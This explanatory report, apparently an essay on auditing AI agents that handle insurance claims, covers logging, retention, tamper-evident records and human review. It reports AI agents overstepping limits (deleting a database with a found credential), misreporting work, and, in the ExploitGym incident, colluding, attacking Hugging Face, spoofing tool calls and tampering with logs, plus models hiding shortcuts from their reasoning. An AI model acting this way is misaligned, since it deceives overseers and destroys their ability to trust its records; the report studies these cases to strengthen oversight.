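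Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, also want developers to log the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how documents influenced it. This text can give investigators good leads, but it can be incomplete, so the insurer should label it as model-written and base the customer's explanation on the recorded facts and rules. A raw log wouldn't be an adequate explanation either. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about an automated credit check, that a firm must explain intelligibly the procedure it actually applied to a person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

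Some decisions aren't based on a rule. If the model concludes from a photograph that a pipe leaked slowly rather than burst, the log can record the photograph and the conclusion, but not a reliable reason. Rerunning the claim later won't reliably recover the reason, because suppliers withdraw old models and the same model may answer differently the second time. This is another reason to leave judgements that cost the customer money to a handler, who can record their reasons.

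### Where to capture the events

The harness is the best place to record most events because it handles the instructions, tool arguments, permission decisions and approvals, and can attach the claim number to each. But it records nothing about agents that run outside it, and it can't confirm that a payment reached the customer's bank.

A network gateway is a server that all traffic to models and tools has to pass through. It can record traffic from every supplier's models in one format and reveal agents that employees set up without telling anyone. But it can't record work that stays on one computer, such as editing a file, and it can't link a request to a claim unless the harness adds the claim number to the request.

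An insurer can use a vendor's compliance interface to download the vendor's own record of sessions by the insurer's staff. The staff can't easily alter that record, but the vendor decides what it contains.

The system of record has the authoritative account of what changed, when, and under which login, but it normally doesn't include why. For the small-claims agent, the insurer needs records from both the harness and the systems of record, joined by claim number. The gateway's records and the vendor's copy are useful mainly for finding activity the harness missed.

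### What suppliers' products record in late 2026

Once a firm switches on the Compliance API, Anthropic keeps transcripts of the firm's employees' sessions in Claude Code and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* lists prompts, answers, tool calls and the text of tool results, which Anthropic keeps for six years by default. The transcripts leave out the model's thinking, the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tool definitions, and images and PDFs. Anthropic cuts off each tool input or text result at 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer requests more. An auditor could therefore read what Claude did with a scanned invoice, but would have to find the scan and the system prompt elsewhere.

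The transcripts don't cover Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms, so a bank that buys Claude that way needs another source of records. They also exclude sessions that ended before the firm switched the interface on.

The gap is larger for agents that a firm builds itself. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, the interface provides administrative events, such as the creation of a key, for the Claude Platform, which developers use to build such agents, but it provides no prompts or responses. An insurer that built its small-claims agent there and relied only on the compliance interface would have no record of the agent's claim decisions.

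The firm would have to record the decisions in its harness. According to Anthropic, agents built on its Agent SDK, a toolkit for custom agents, run Claude Code in the background. They therefore produce the same telemetry as Claude Code and can export it to a server the firm runs. The telemetry includes each tool call and each permission decision, and records whether a person or a setting made the decision. The default settings suit debugging. They hide prompt content and tool arguments, and even if a firm turns on tool details, the software shortens any argument longer than 512 characters. Administrators should also lock the settings so that developers can't turn the export off.

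OpenAI offers a similar mix. Its *Governance* page lists prompts, responses, user, time, model and token counts among the data that firms can export from its coding agent, Codex. The search company Elastic, whose software collects these logs, also lists Codex's tool calls, as well as the runs, memory access and connector calls of custom workspace agents. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex's own telemetry also records whether a person or a setting approved each tool. OpenAI's compliance platform delivers log files that nobody can alter, but in June 2026 OpenAI kept them for only 30 days and advised customers who need them longer to download them continuously.

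Salesforce, whose business software many insurers use, lets customers export session data from its Agentforce agents, including messages, model calls and actions. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* limits each request to one session from the previous 72 hours. An insurer with 2,000 claims a day would have to make at least 2,000 requests a day, and could no longer export a session this way once it was more than three days old.

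### How long to keep the log, and who may read it

The AI Act's six-month minimum applies only to high-risk systems and would be too short for claims. New York requires insurers to keep a claim file for at least six calendar years after the claim closes. California requires them to keep files for the current year and the four before it, and each file must be detailed enough for an examiner to reconstruct the events and their dates. An insurer that deleted its agent's log after six months would still have a file showing a payment of €330, but no evidence of how the agent arrived at it.

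EU data protection law, however, allows a firm to keep personal data only as long as it needs them. It makes sense to keep the decision record as long as the claim file, and to delete debugging traces and full prompts after perhaps six to twelve months unless there is a dispute.

Suppliers' settings can undermine a plan for keeping logs. If a firm sets employees' Claude chats to expire after 30 days, Anthropic applies the same period to their Claude Code transcripts, and lengthening the period later doesn't restore anything that has already expired.

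A full log of prompts copies whatever customers sent, which in an injury claim includes medical reports. Anthropic warns that it doesn't mask personal data or passwords in its transcripts. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's point that logs can become a target for attackers and need separate protection.

Fatouros and colleagues reduce the risk by storing references to sensitive evidence instead of copies wherever they can. For example, the log contains a medical report's number and hash, and a reader needs separate permission to open the report. References work only while the original remains unchanged. If the policy database overwrites a customer's old address, the insurer needs either a history of that record or a copy of the few fields the agent used.

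The head of claims can work with totals, and engineers usually can with traces that contain no names. Compliance staff and auditors need individual cases, and the insurer should record each time someone opens one. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people have a right to ask when and why a firm consulted their data, though normally not which employee did so. The insurer therefore needs to be able to search the log by customer as well as by claim.

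Customers may also ask the insurer to delete their data. It can refuse while a law requires it to keep the claim file or while it needs the data for a legal claim, but neither reason covers a stray copy in an engineer's debugging tool. One practical way to handle deletion is to encrypt the content of each claim with a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends. The content then becomes unreadable, but the sequence of events stays intact.

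The log also monitors employees, because it records how long each handler spent on an approval. Claude Code's telemetry measures the time a developer spends typing and reading. In Germany, the works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff performance. An insurer should agree in advance how it may use these data, because handlers who expect to be ranked by speed have a reason to approve claims without reading them.

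### The log of one burst-pipe claim

This illustrative log records the agent's handling of the €430 claim as 40 events. Each tool call that goes ahead produces four events: the model's output, the request, the permission decision and the result.

| Events | What happened | Main contents of the log | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The claim arrives and a session starts | Claim number, session identifier, credential, versions of model, harness, instructions and permission table | Claims system, harness |
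| 4–7 | The agent reads the invoice | Document number and hash, date, trade, total of €430 | Harness |
| 8–11 | It fetches the policy | Policy number, version of the record, cover in force, excess of €100 | Harness, policy system |
| 12–15 | It fetches the policy terms | Edition, clause on water damage | Harness, policy system |
| 16–19 | It adds an assessment to the claim file | "Covered", with the facts and the clause | Harness, claims system |
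| 20–23 | It requests payment | Rule for payments up to €1,000, €430 less €100, payment number, two-hour hold | Harness, payment system |
| 24–26 | It tries to send a letter in its own words | The draft, the refusal, the rule that allows only templates | Harness |
| 27–30 | It sends the standard payment notice | Template version, reference to the address, one-hour hold | Harness, mail system |
| 31–33 | The session ends | Final output, time, cancellation of the credential | Harness |
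| 34–37 | The letter and the money go out, the bank confirms, and the claim closes | Times, €330, bank reference | Mail, payment and claims systems |
| 38–40 | A handler checks the claim in the next day's sample | Reason for selection, handler, time the file was opened, "agree" | Claims system |

A clerk could answer the customer's question from events 4 to 23. An auditor starting from the bank statement would begin at event 36 and use the payment number to trace the earlier events. The refused letter did no harm, but if the agent tries to send such a letter in one claim in ten, its instructions probably need rewriting.

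If an average event takes 6 KB, a claim with 40 events produces 240 KB, and 2,000 claims a day produce 480 MB. That is about 88 GB in six months, or just over 1 TB in six years. At roughly two US cents per gigabyte a month, a common price for ordinary cloud storage, storing all six years of logs would cost about $21 a month. Searchable log services and the people who maintain them cost more, but storage costs alone don't justify logging only a sample of claims.

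The figures hold only if the insurer avoids storing the same material repeatedly. Copying three photographs of 3 MB each into the log would add 9 MB per claim, or 18 GB a day, so the log should refer to the copies already in the claim file. Model calls also repeat material, because the harness typically resends the whole conversation with each call. If the first of the eight calls in this claim contains 20 KB and each later one adds 10 KB, the inputs total 440 KB, nearly twice the size of the entire log above. The harness can instead store each message once and list which messages it sent in each call, and in what order, so that an investigator can still rebuild exactly what the model received.

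## Checking that the log is complete and true

Even a detailed log of an insurance claim can mislead an investigator. Entries may be missing or altered. Others may misstate what the agent did, or give a reason that had little to do with its decision. Each fault needs its own test, because checking that nobody has changed the log doesn't show whether its entries were accurate when they were recorded.

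| Property | How the burst-pipe log could lack it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The customer received €330, but the log contains no payment request | Match every change in the system of record to a log entry |
| Unaltered | Someone edited the invoice total a week later | Recompute the log's hashes and compare them with a copy kept elsewhere |
| Accurate about actions | The agent reported a letter that never went out | Compare the report with the mail system's own record |
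| Accurate about reasons | The agent cited a policy clause, but the customer's address tipped the decision | Change one fact and rerun the claim |

### Matching the log against the business systems

To test completeness, the insurer has to start from the business systems, since nobody can find a missing entry by reading the log. For each change in the claims, payment and mail systems, software looks for a log entry with the same claim number, action and amount. If there are 10,000 changes in a day and 60 have no matching entry, 0.6% of the changes are unexplained.

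The next step is to find out what the 60 are. Perhaps 45 are entries that arrived late and appear in the next day's match, and ten are changes made by a nightly program that somebody set up under the agent's account. That leaves five payments nobody can explain. An insurer might tolerate some late entries, but it should investigate every unexplained payment.

The match should cover all changes that no employee or known program accounts for, not only those made under the agent's login. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a credential it had found in a file, so a search under its own account might have missed the deletion. It also helps to check log entries against the records of the systems the agent used. A log entry for a payment that the payment system never received may point to a crash, or to an agent that reported work it hadn't done.

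Some older systems don't store a claim number with each change, so a person has to trace the changes by hand. An auditor may also want a check that doesn't depend on the insurer's own matching software. In both cases a random sample helps. If 1% of changes are unlogged, the chance that a sample of *n* changes contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of changes are unlogged, an auditor who checks a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. With a sample of 50, the chance is about 40%. The auditor must draw the sample from the system of record, because unlogged changes can't appear in a sample of log entries. Finding no gap among 299 changes suggests that the unlogged share is below 1%, which could still mean dozens of changes a day. If a thief hid a single payment among 10,000 changes, a sample of 299 would have a 3% chance of including it.

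### Gaps in suppliers' logs

Matching changes against the log can't reveal a missing record of something the agent only read, because reading a file changes nothing. In July 2025, a researcher at the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, sometimes summarised a file without recording the access in the audit log. This depended on how the user worded the request, so an employee could cause it deliberately or by accident. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Microsoft rated the fault "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August and decided not to tell customers. Another researcher had disclosed the same fault a year earlier, and heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft knew about it for months.

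Microsoft now documents that the audit log records Copilot's prompts and responses, with references to the files it accessed, but the fix can't recreate entries that Copilot never wrote. If an insurer investigates a leak from early 2025, a missing entry doesn't prove that nobody opened the file. Microsoft charges separately for logging AI applications from other companies and keeps those logs for 180 days, slightly less than the six months that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

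Logging gaps can also return after they are fixed. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes gaps in Microsoft's tool for building agents. Researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, created an agent, changed its settings, waited a day and searched the log. Four kinds of change were missing, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. They included changes to an agent's login requirements and to its conversation logging, so someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to the public and turned off the record of its conversations without either change appearing in the log. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October 2025, but in November logging for two of the four kinds of change became unreliable again. It was still unreliable when Datadog published in March 2026, and Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't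 reproduce the problem.

Other gaps arise when a supplier launches a product before building its logging. In February 2026, Anthropic's audit tools didn't capture Cowork sessions, according to *Audit & Compliance*, an unofficial guide from Claude for Operators. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced beta coverage of both products, excluding Claude Code on the web.

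An insurer can copy Datadog's method without special skill. A staff member works through a fixed list of actions on a dummy claim, such as opening a file, requesting a payment that the system will refuse and changing a permission. The next day they check that every action is in the log. The Copilot Studio case is a good reason to repeat the test monthly and after each software update.

The insurer can also allow an action only if it has been logged. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes this for code releases. A checking program looks for a signed record of the agent sessions that produced a change, and blocks the release if the record is missing. The paper warns that GitHub, a widely used service for storing code, treats a skipped check as a pass, so the check has to fail outright when it finds no record. A payment system could apply the same rule at the end of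 its two-hour hold and release the €330 only if it finds the matching log entry. A logging fault would then stop payments, but for a few hours that is probably better than paying claims with no record.

### What hash chains and signatures prove

A complete log is little use if someone can edit it afterwards. In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the invoice total in event 7 of the burst-pipe log, the hash of event 7 no longer matches the one stored in event 8. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every later hash, which a computer can do in seconds. The insurer should therefore copy the latest hash every hour or so to a system the log's administrators can't access, such as one that internal audit controls. The copy also makes it possible to detect the deletion of the most recent entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but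 valid chain.

The logging software digitally signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. As Kainan and Hershman explain, a valid signature shows that a known signer produced this exact record. It doesn't show that the record includes everything relevant or that its contents are true. If the harness had failed to record the three events in which the agent tried to send a letter in its own words, the signature on the other 37 events would still be valid. A signature also can't stop anyone from deleting the whole record.

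In Kainan and Hershman's design, the software signs the log when the work is complete. A claim can stay open for weeks, and if someone altered an entry during that time, the software would sign the false version. An insurer should therefore sign the log at least daily. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for managing code releases, and they report no results from live use. But the methods for signing and checking records are much older than AI agents, so an insurer can benefit from them without relying on the new parts of the design.

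Write-once storage blocks all changes and deletions until a set date, even by an administrator. The insurer can still meet its duty to erase personal data by destroying a claim's encryption key. If it computes the hashes from the encrypted text, it can still verify the hash chain afterwards.

None of this helps if the agent can access the log before the software protects it. The harness should send each event immediately to a separate store, and the agent's tools should have no access to that store or to the signing key. A tester can check the protection by changing one amount in a copy of the log, deleting an entry from the middle and removing the last ten entries. The verification software should detect all three changes. The tester should also try to edit a dummy entry in the real store, first with the agent's credential and then with an ordinary administrator's.

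### When the record of an action is false

An agent might report in its closing message that it has paid the customer when the payment failed, much as Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a rollback. An insurer should check the agent's account of its work against the tool's result. This is enough for most mistakes, because the harness records the payment system's error message whatever the agent writes afterwards.

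An incident in July 2026 showed that an agent can sometimes falsify the tool's result as well. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

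Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, although OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found spoofed tool calls, where the transcript shows one command but the agent ran another. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

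All the spoofing that METR found was small in scale, and much of it was obviously a test. The agents also couldn't hide the steps they took to set it up from the transcripts. But the true share is probably above 7%. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied on AI models to search it, and the models missed some spoofing that the investigators already knew about. Successful spoofing is also inherently hard to find. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could redact confidential material, though METR writes that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted.

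The incident supports keeping the authoritative log out of the agent's reach. Several agents found that they could edit or delete logs on the machine where they were working, and correctly concluded that these weren't the real record. Some deleted them anyway in case it helped. Others tried to trigger a reset that would have wiped their recent activity from the transcript. METR saw no sign that these attempts succeeded by 13 July, when its investigation period ended.

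These were capable hacking agents in a hacking test, and they could run any program on their machines. The small-claims agent can call only a handful of tools and can't run code, so it has far less opportunity to falsify a result. A coding agent's situation is much closer to that of the agents in the incident. The best check on either the small-claims agent or a coding agent is a record from a system that the agent doesn't control. The insurer can compare a payment's amount and recipient with the bank statement, and it can rerun a coding agent's tests on a clean machine instead of trusting a transcript that shows them all passing.

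### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

The bank statement can confirm that the agent paid €330, but no outside system records why. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A logged rationale, like the one Allianz wants for every decision, is usually a shorter explanation that the model writes for the reader. Neither is a direct record of the computation that produced the answer.

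In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave models test questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but an insurer can't tell from a well-written rationale whether its own agent does.

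Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete record of what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a good score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model learned to mention shortcuts less, but not to take fewer. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

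*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that tying the penalty to the reasoning caused the drop. However, the first run was small and Google didn't use it for any released model, so the percentages don't show how often commercial agents conceal their reasons.

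An insurer could make a similar mistake by training its agent, or rewriting the agent's instructions, until compliance staff like the rationales. The rationales would read better, but the agent might still make the same decisions.

Leaving the reasoning ungraded during training may not be enough either. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that rewarding results alone can favour self-serving reasoning. If breaking a rule earns more reward on average despite the risk of detection, training also favours reasoning that explains the rule away. The paper analyses incentives and doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice. An insurer that buys a model also can't check how the supplier trained it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic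 for several mistakes of the same kind as Google's, and credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding them.

### What written reasoning is still good for

There is still a strong case for reading a model's reasoning wherever the supplier makes it available. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes using one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor could be far more effective when it read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs, even though it was the weaker model. Research by Google DeepMind, discussed in METR (2025), found that written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A model can answer an easy question without writing out its reasoning, but it can leave out less when the problem is hard.

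In the Hugging Face transcripts, for example, agents that were working out how to falsify their recorded actions discussed the plan openly in their reasoning and did little to disguise that reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning. Anyone who read only the tool calls would have found it much harder to work out what the agents were doing.

This evidence is consistent with Google's finding if an insurer gives more weight to an admission than to the absence of one. If an agent writes that it is skipping the fraud check because of an instruction in the invoice, the insurer should act at once. The insurer learns much less from a rationale that contains nothing suspicious.

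A logged rationale is therefore useful for finding claims that need a closer look. Software can flag a rationale that cites a clause missing from the customer's policy, mentions a fact that isn't in the file or refers to instructions in an uploaded document. A handler can also use the rationale to find the relevant page of a long report more quickly. But the insurer shouldn't offer the rationale to a court or regulator as proof of why the agent decided as it did, and certainly not as proof that a customer's neighbourhood played no part.

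### Changing one fact and rerunning the claim

The insurer can test whether a fact influenced the agent by changing that fact and seeing whether the outcome changes. It copies the claim into a test system that can't pay anyone, changes the one fact, and runs the claim again with the model version, the instructions and the rest of the file unchanged. Anthropic's experiment with hints used the same logic.

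Suppose the agent refers a water damage claim to a handler and gives as its reason that the invoice doesn't name the plumber's firm. The insurer adds a name and reruns the claim. If the agent still refers it, the missing name can't have been the whole reason. The insurer needs to run each version several times because a model may answer differently each time. If the agent refers the original in 18 of 20 runs and the changed version in 3 of 20, the name clearly matters. If it refers the changed version in 16 of 20 instead, the insurer has learned very little.

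The test is most useful for facts that the rationale never mentions. To check whether the agent treats neighbourhoods differently, the insurer could rerun 200 past claims unchanged, then rerun them with addresses from another part of the city. Suppose four outcomes change in the first run, which is the normal variation, and 18 change in the second. If most of the extra changes are referrals to a handler, customers in that area probably wait longer for their money. If the rationales cite only unclear photographs, the insurer also knows that they are incomplete.

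The test is easy to get wrong. If the insurer changes the address on the policy but not on the plumber's invoice, the agent may refer the claim because the two don't match, and the result will look like discrimination. If the insurer changes every written address but leaves in a photograph of the street, the agent may still recognise the neighbourhood, and the test will understate the effect. The insurer also has to run the test while the supplier still offers the same model version. Even then, the reruns show how the agent tends to treat such a claim, not exactly why it made one particular decision months ago.

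## Making human review catch errors

The last entry in the burst-pipe claim's log records that a handler opened the file in the next day's sample and marked it "agree". That entry can be complete, unaltered and accurate even if the handler barely glanced at the invoice. The protection the check gave depends on how likely the handler was to notice a mistake. In one large recent test, reviewers missed about six out of seven dangerous actions.

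### Four points at which a person can intervene

Prior approval means that a person must approve the agent's action before it takes effect. It is the only form of oversight that can stop a wrongful refusal from reaching the customer. It covers only what the agent proposes, so if the agent never processes a claim, the reviewer has nothing to approve. It also makes every customer wait, including those whose claims raise no problems.

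In live supervision, a person watches the agent work and can stop it. A supervisor might notice that the agent has begun to reject every invoice from one plumbing firm, which a handler who sees single claims could easily miss. Live supervision can't prevent the first few errors, and a person is too slow to stop a single fast action, such as when an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. A supervisor has a realistic chance of stopping a wrong payment only because the payment system holds the money for two hours.

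In later review, a person checks all or a sample of the actions an agent has already taken. The money has usually been paid out by then, so the review mainly stops the same error from happening again. But because no customer is waiting, the reviewer can spend twenty minutes on a file and phone people involved in the claim, such as the plumber.

An appeal is the last chance to correct a mistake that every earlier check missed. When a customer objects, a person other than the handler who approved the first decision should decide the claim afresh. This only helps customers who complain, so appeals are unlikely to reveal overpayments. Customers also need to be able to reach a person. Allianz writes that its customers always have access to a human contact, so that they don't get stuck in an "AI loop".

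### How well people check an AI system's work

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test mentioned above, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, a coding agent, in an environment built for the study. The agent asked for permission before it ran commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

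Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

The testers had less to lose than a claims handler whose name goes on the decision, so 13.6% may be too pessimistic for an insurer. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces these approvals. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss because the stakes were equally low throughout. However, testers with long sessions may have differed from the others.

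Psychologists call this over-reliance on a machine "automation bias". *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, a 2026 blog essay, recounts a 1999 flight-simulation experiment in which people relying on an automated aid missed 41% of events when it failed to warn them, while people working without the aid missed 3%. The essay also describes Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948 to 1950, in which people watching for rare signals became much less accurate within half an hour. A claims agent that is right 98% of the time creates both conditions, because the handler has good reason to trust it and very few errors to find.

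Many users of coding agents have stopped approving each action. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise agents, which The Greek Courier reproduces in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%, according to *The Human in the Loop Illusion* in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki, a set of online notes on the study.

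These users seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works. Anthropic's figures don't show whether they caught more mistakes that way, and part of the shift may just be people changing a default setting they found annoying. Live supervision is a poor model for an insurer because it works for a developer following one or two agents on a project she knows well, and nobody can follow 2,000 claims that way.

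The best evidence on how reviewers change over months comes from public software projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews in 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Average comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects.

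Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had learned to trust good agents, a growing backlog wore them down, or approval had become a habit. They favour habit, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. I think that argument is weaker than it looks.

Better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. The study does show that approval of agents' work tends to rise with experience, whether or not the rise is justified.

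### Cigna and UnitedHealth

Two American lawsuits illustrate the risks of insurers relying on quick human sign-off. Both concern older algorithms rather than agents, and no court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true.

Cigna, a health insurer, uses software called PxDx to flag claims in which the treatment doesn't match the diagnosis. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported, based on internal documents and accounts from former executives, that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening the files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. The resulting lawsuit cites more than 300,000 denials over two months, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. Doctors allegedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and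 one medical director allegedly rejected 60,000 in a month (Axios, *AI lawsuits spread to health*, 2023). Even working 160 hours that month on nothing else, that director would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The judge sided with Cigna on other points, accepting that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Patients rarely have a way to find out which software handled their claim.

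The case was still running in late August 2026. In a joint filing in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna Corporation* (2026), the parties named two remaining plaintiffs and proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The trial date is 30 November 2027, and a similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

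The UnitedHealth case is more about pressure on reviewers than speed. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the company's nH Predict software compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used this prediction in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care. The company denies this, and a spokesperson told Becker’s that the tool is a guide for providers and families and isn't used to make coverage decisions.

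Managers allegedly set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the software projected, according to a STAT investigation summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the reports are right, employees could in theory disagree with the software but had a strong reason not to.

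The breach of contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's policy documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to produce documents on whether nH Predict was designed to replace physicians, on how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and on what its internal AI review board had examined (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026)). It didn't order disclosure of the source code. Any insurer that relies on human review should assume that a court may one day read its staff targets. Georgetown Litigation Tracker's list of filings through 18 September shows no final judgment or decision on class certification.

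The case also illustrates how little appeals can do alone. The plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure is not the software's error rate, though people often quote it as such, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Across private Medicare plans, patients appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to Potter. About 2.8 million denials were therefore never appealed.

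### What a reviewer needs

A handler must be able to reject the agent's proposal without asking a manager or being punished for it. That rules out targets for agreeing with the agent and makes speed targets risky. The screen design matters too, because a tired handler will approve if approval takes one click and rejection takes a form with six fields.

The handler also needs enough time to review each claim. The insurer can find out how much by timing careful handlers on typical claims, then search the log for approvals that took far less. Some of these will be easy cases, but if a handler approves a forty-page file in five seconds, a colleague should check it again.

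For the riskiest decisions, the handler should see the evidence before the agent's recommendation. In the burst-pipe claim, the screen would first show the invoice and the policy and ask what the insurer owes. The agent's figure would appear only after the handler entered €330. If the two figures differed, one of them would need rechecking. The 1999 flight experiment gives some reason to expect this to help, because the people without an aid did their own checking, but it didn't test the order of display. The handler also has to repeat much of the agent's work, so the method makes little sense for a €60 window pane.

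Training works best when it uses the agent's actual mistakes. A handler who has seen the agent read a quotation as an invoice will look for that mistake next time. Allianz trains employees to interpret and challenge AI recommendations, though it doesn't publish results. Handlers also need to hear about the errors they missed. Otherwise, a handler who approves a wrong payment sees only that approving was quick and caused no apparent problem.

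The insurer can measure how many errors handlers catch by deliberately adding some to their work. For example, it can take an old claim, change the proposed payment from €330 to €730 and mix it in with a handler's real claims. A block in the payment system prevents the payment if the handler approves it. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked similarly. The added errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, because any handler would query an obvious error such as a plumber's bill for €43,000.

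Each handler sees too few seeded errors to be judged quickly. If one handler catches 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. If a team catches 120 of 200, the plausible range for the team's rate narrows to between 53% and 67%.

Seeded errors can also help an insurer set a daily limit on the cases each handler reviews. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 requests, but a claim takes longer to judge than a command, so an insurer shouldn't copy that number. It should compare how many seeded errors its handlers catch in their first hour and their fifth. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having somebody recheck long unbroken runs of approvals, both of which an insurer could do cheaply.

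### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Many firms will be tempted to skip the seeded errors and watch the override rate, the share of agent proposals that human reviewers change or reject. If handlers never change a correct proposal, then:

override rate = agent's error rate × share of errors that handlers catch

Very different situations can produce the same override rate.

| Agent's error rate | Share of errors caught | Override rate | Errors missed in 2,000 claims |
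|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0 |
| 2% | 60% | 1.2% | 16 |
| 12% | 10% | 1.2% | 216 |

A head of claims who knows only that handlers override 1.2% of an agent's proposals can't tell whether the agent is excellent or is bad and has inattentive reviewers. Adding deliberate errors to the proposals shows what share of errors the handlers catch. If they catch 60% of the deliberate errors, the agent's own error rate is probably about 2% (1.2% divided by 0.6).

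Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, a figure that Anthropic emphasises and takes as a sign that many click without reading. They may well do so, but careful users would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were harmless. The test with seeded commands is much better evidence.

A falling override rate could mean that the supplier has improved the model or that handlers have stopped checking its proposals. A high rate isn't necessarily good, since some handlers may be overriding proposals that were right. The insurer needs a second, careful review of some overrides as well as some approvals.

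### Staffing the review of 2,000 claims

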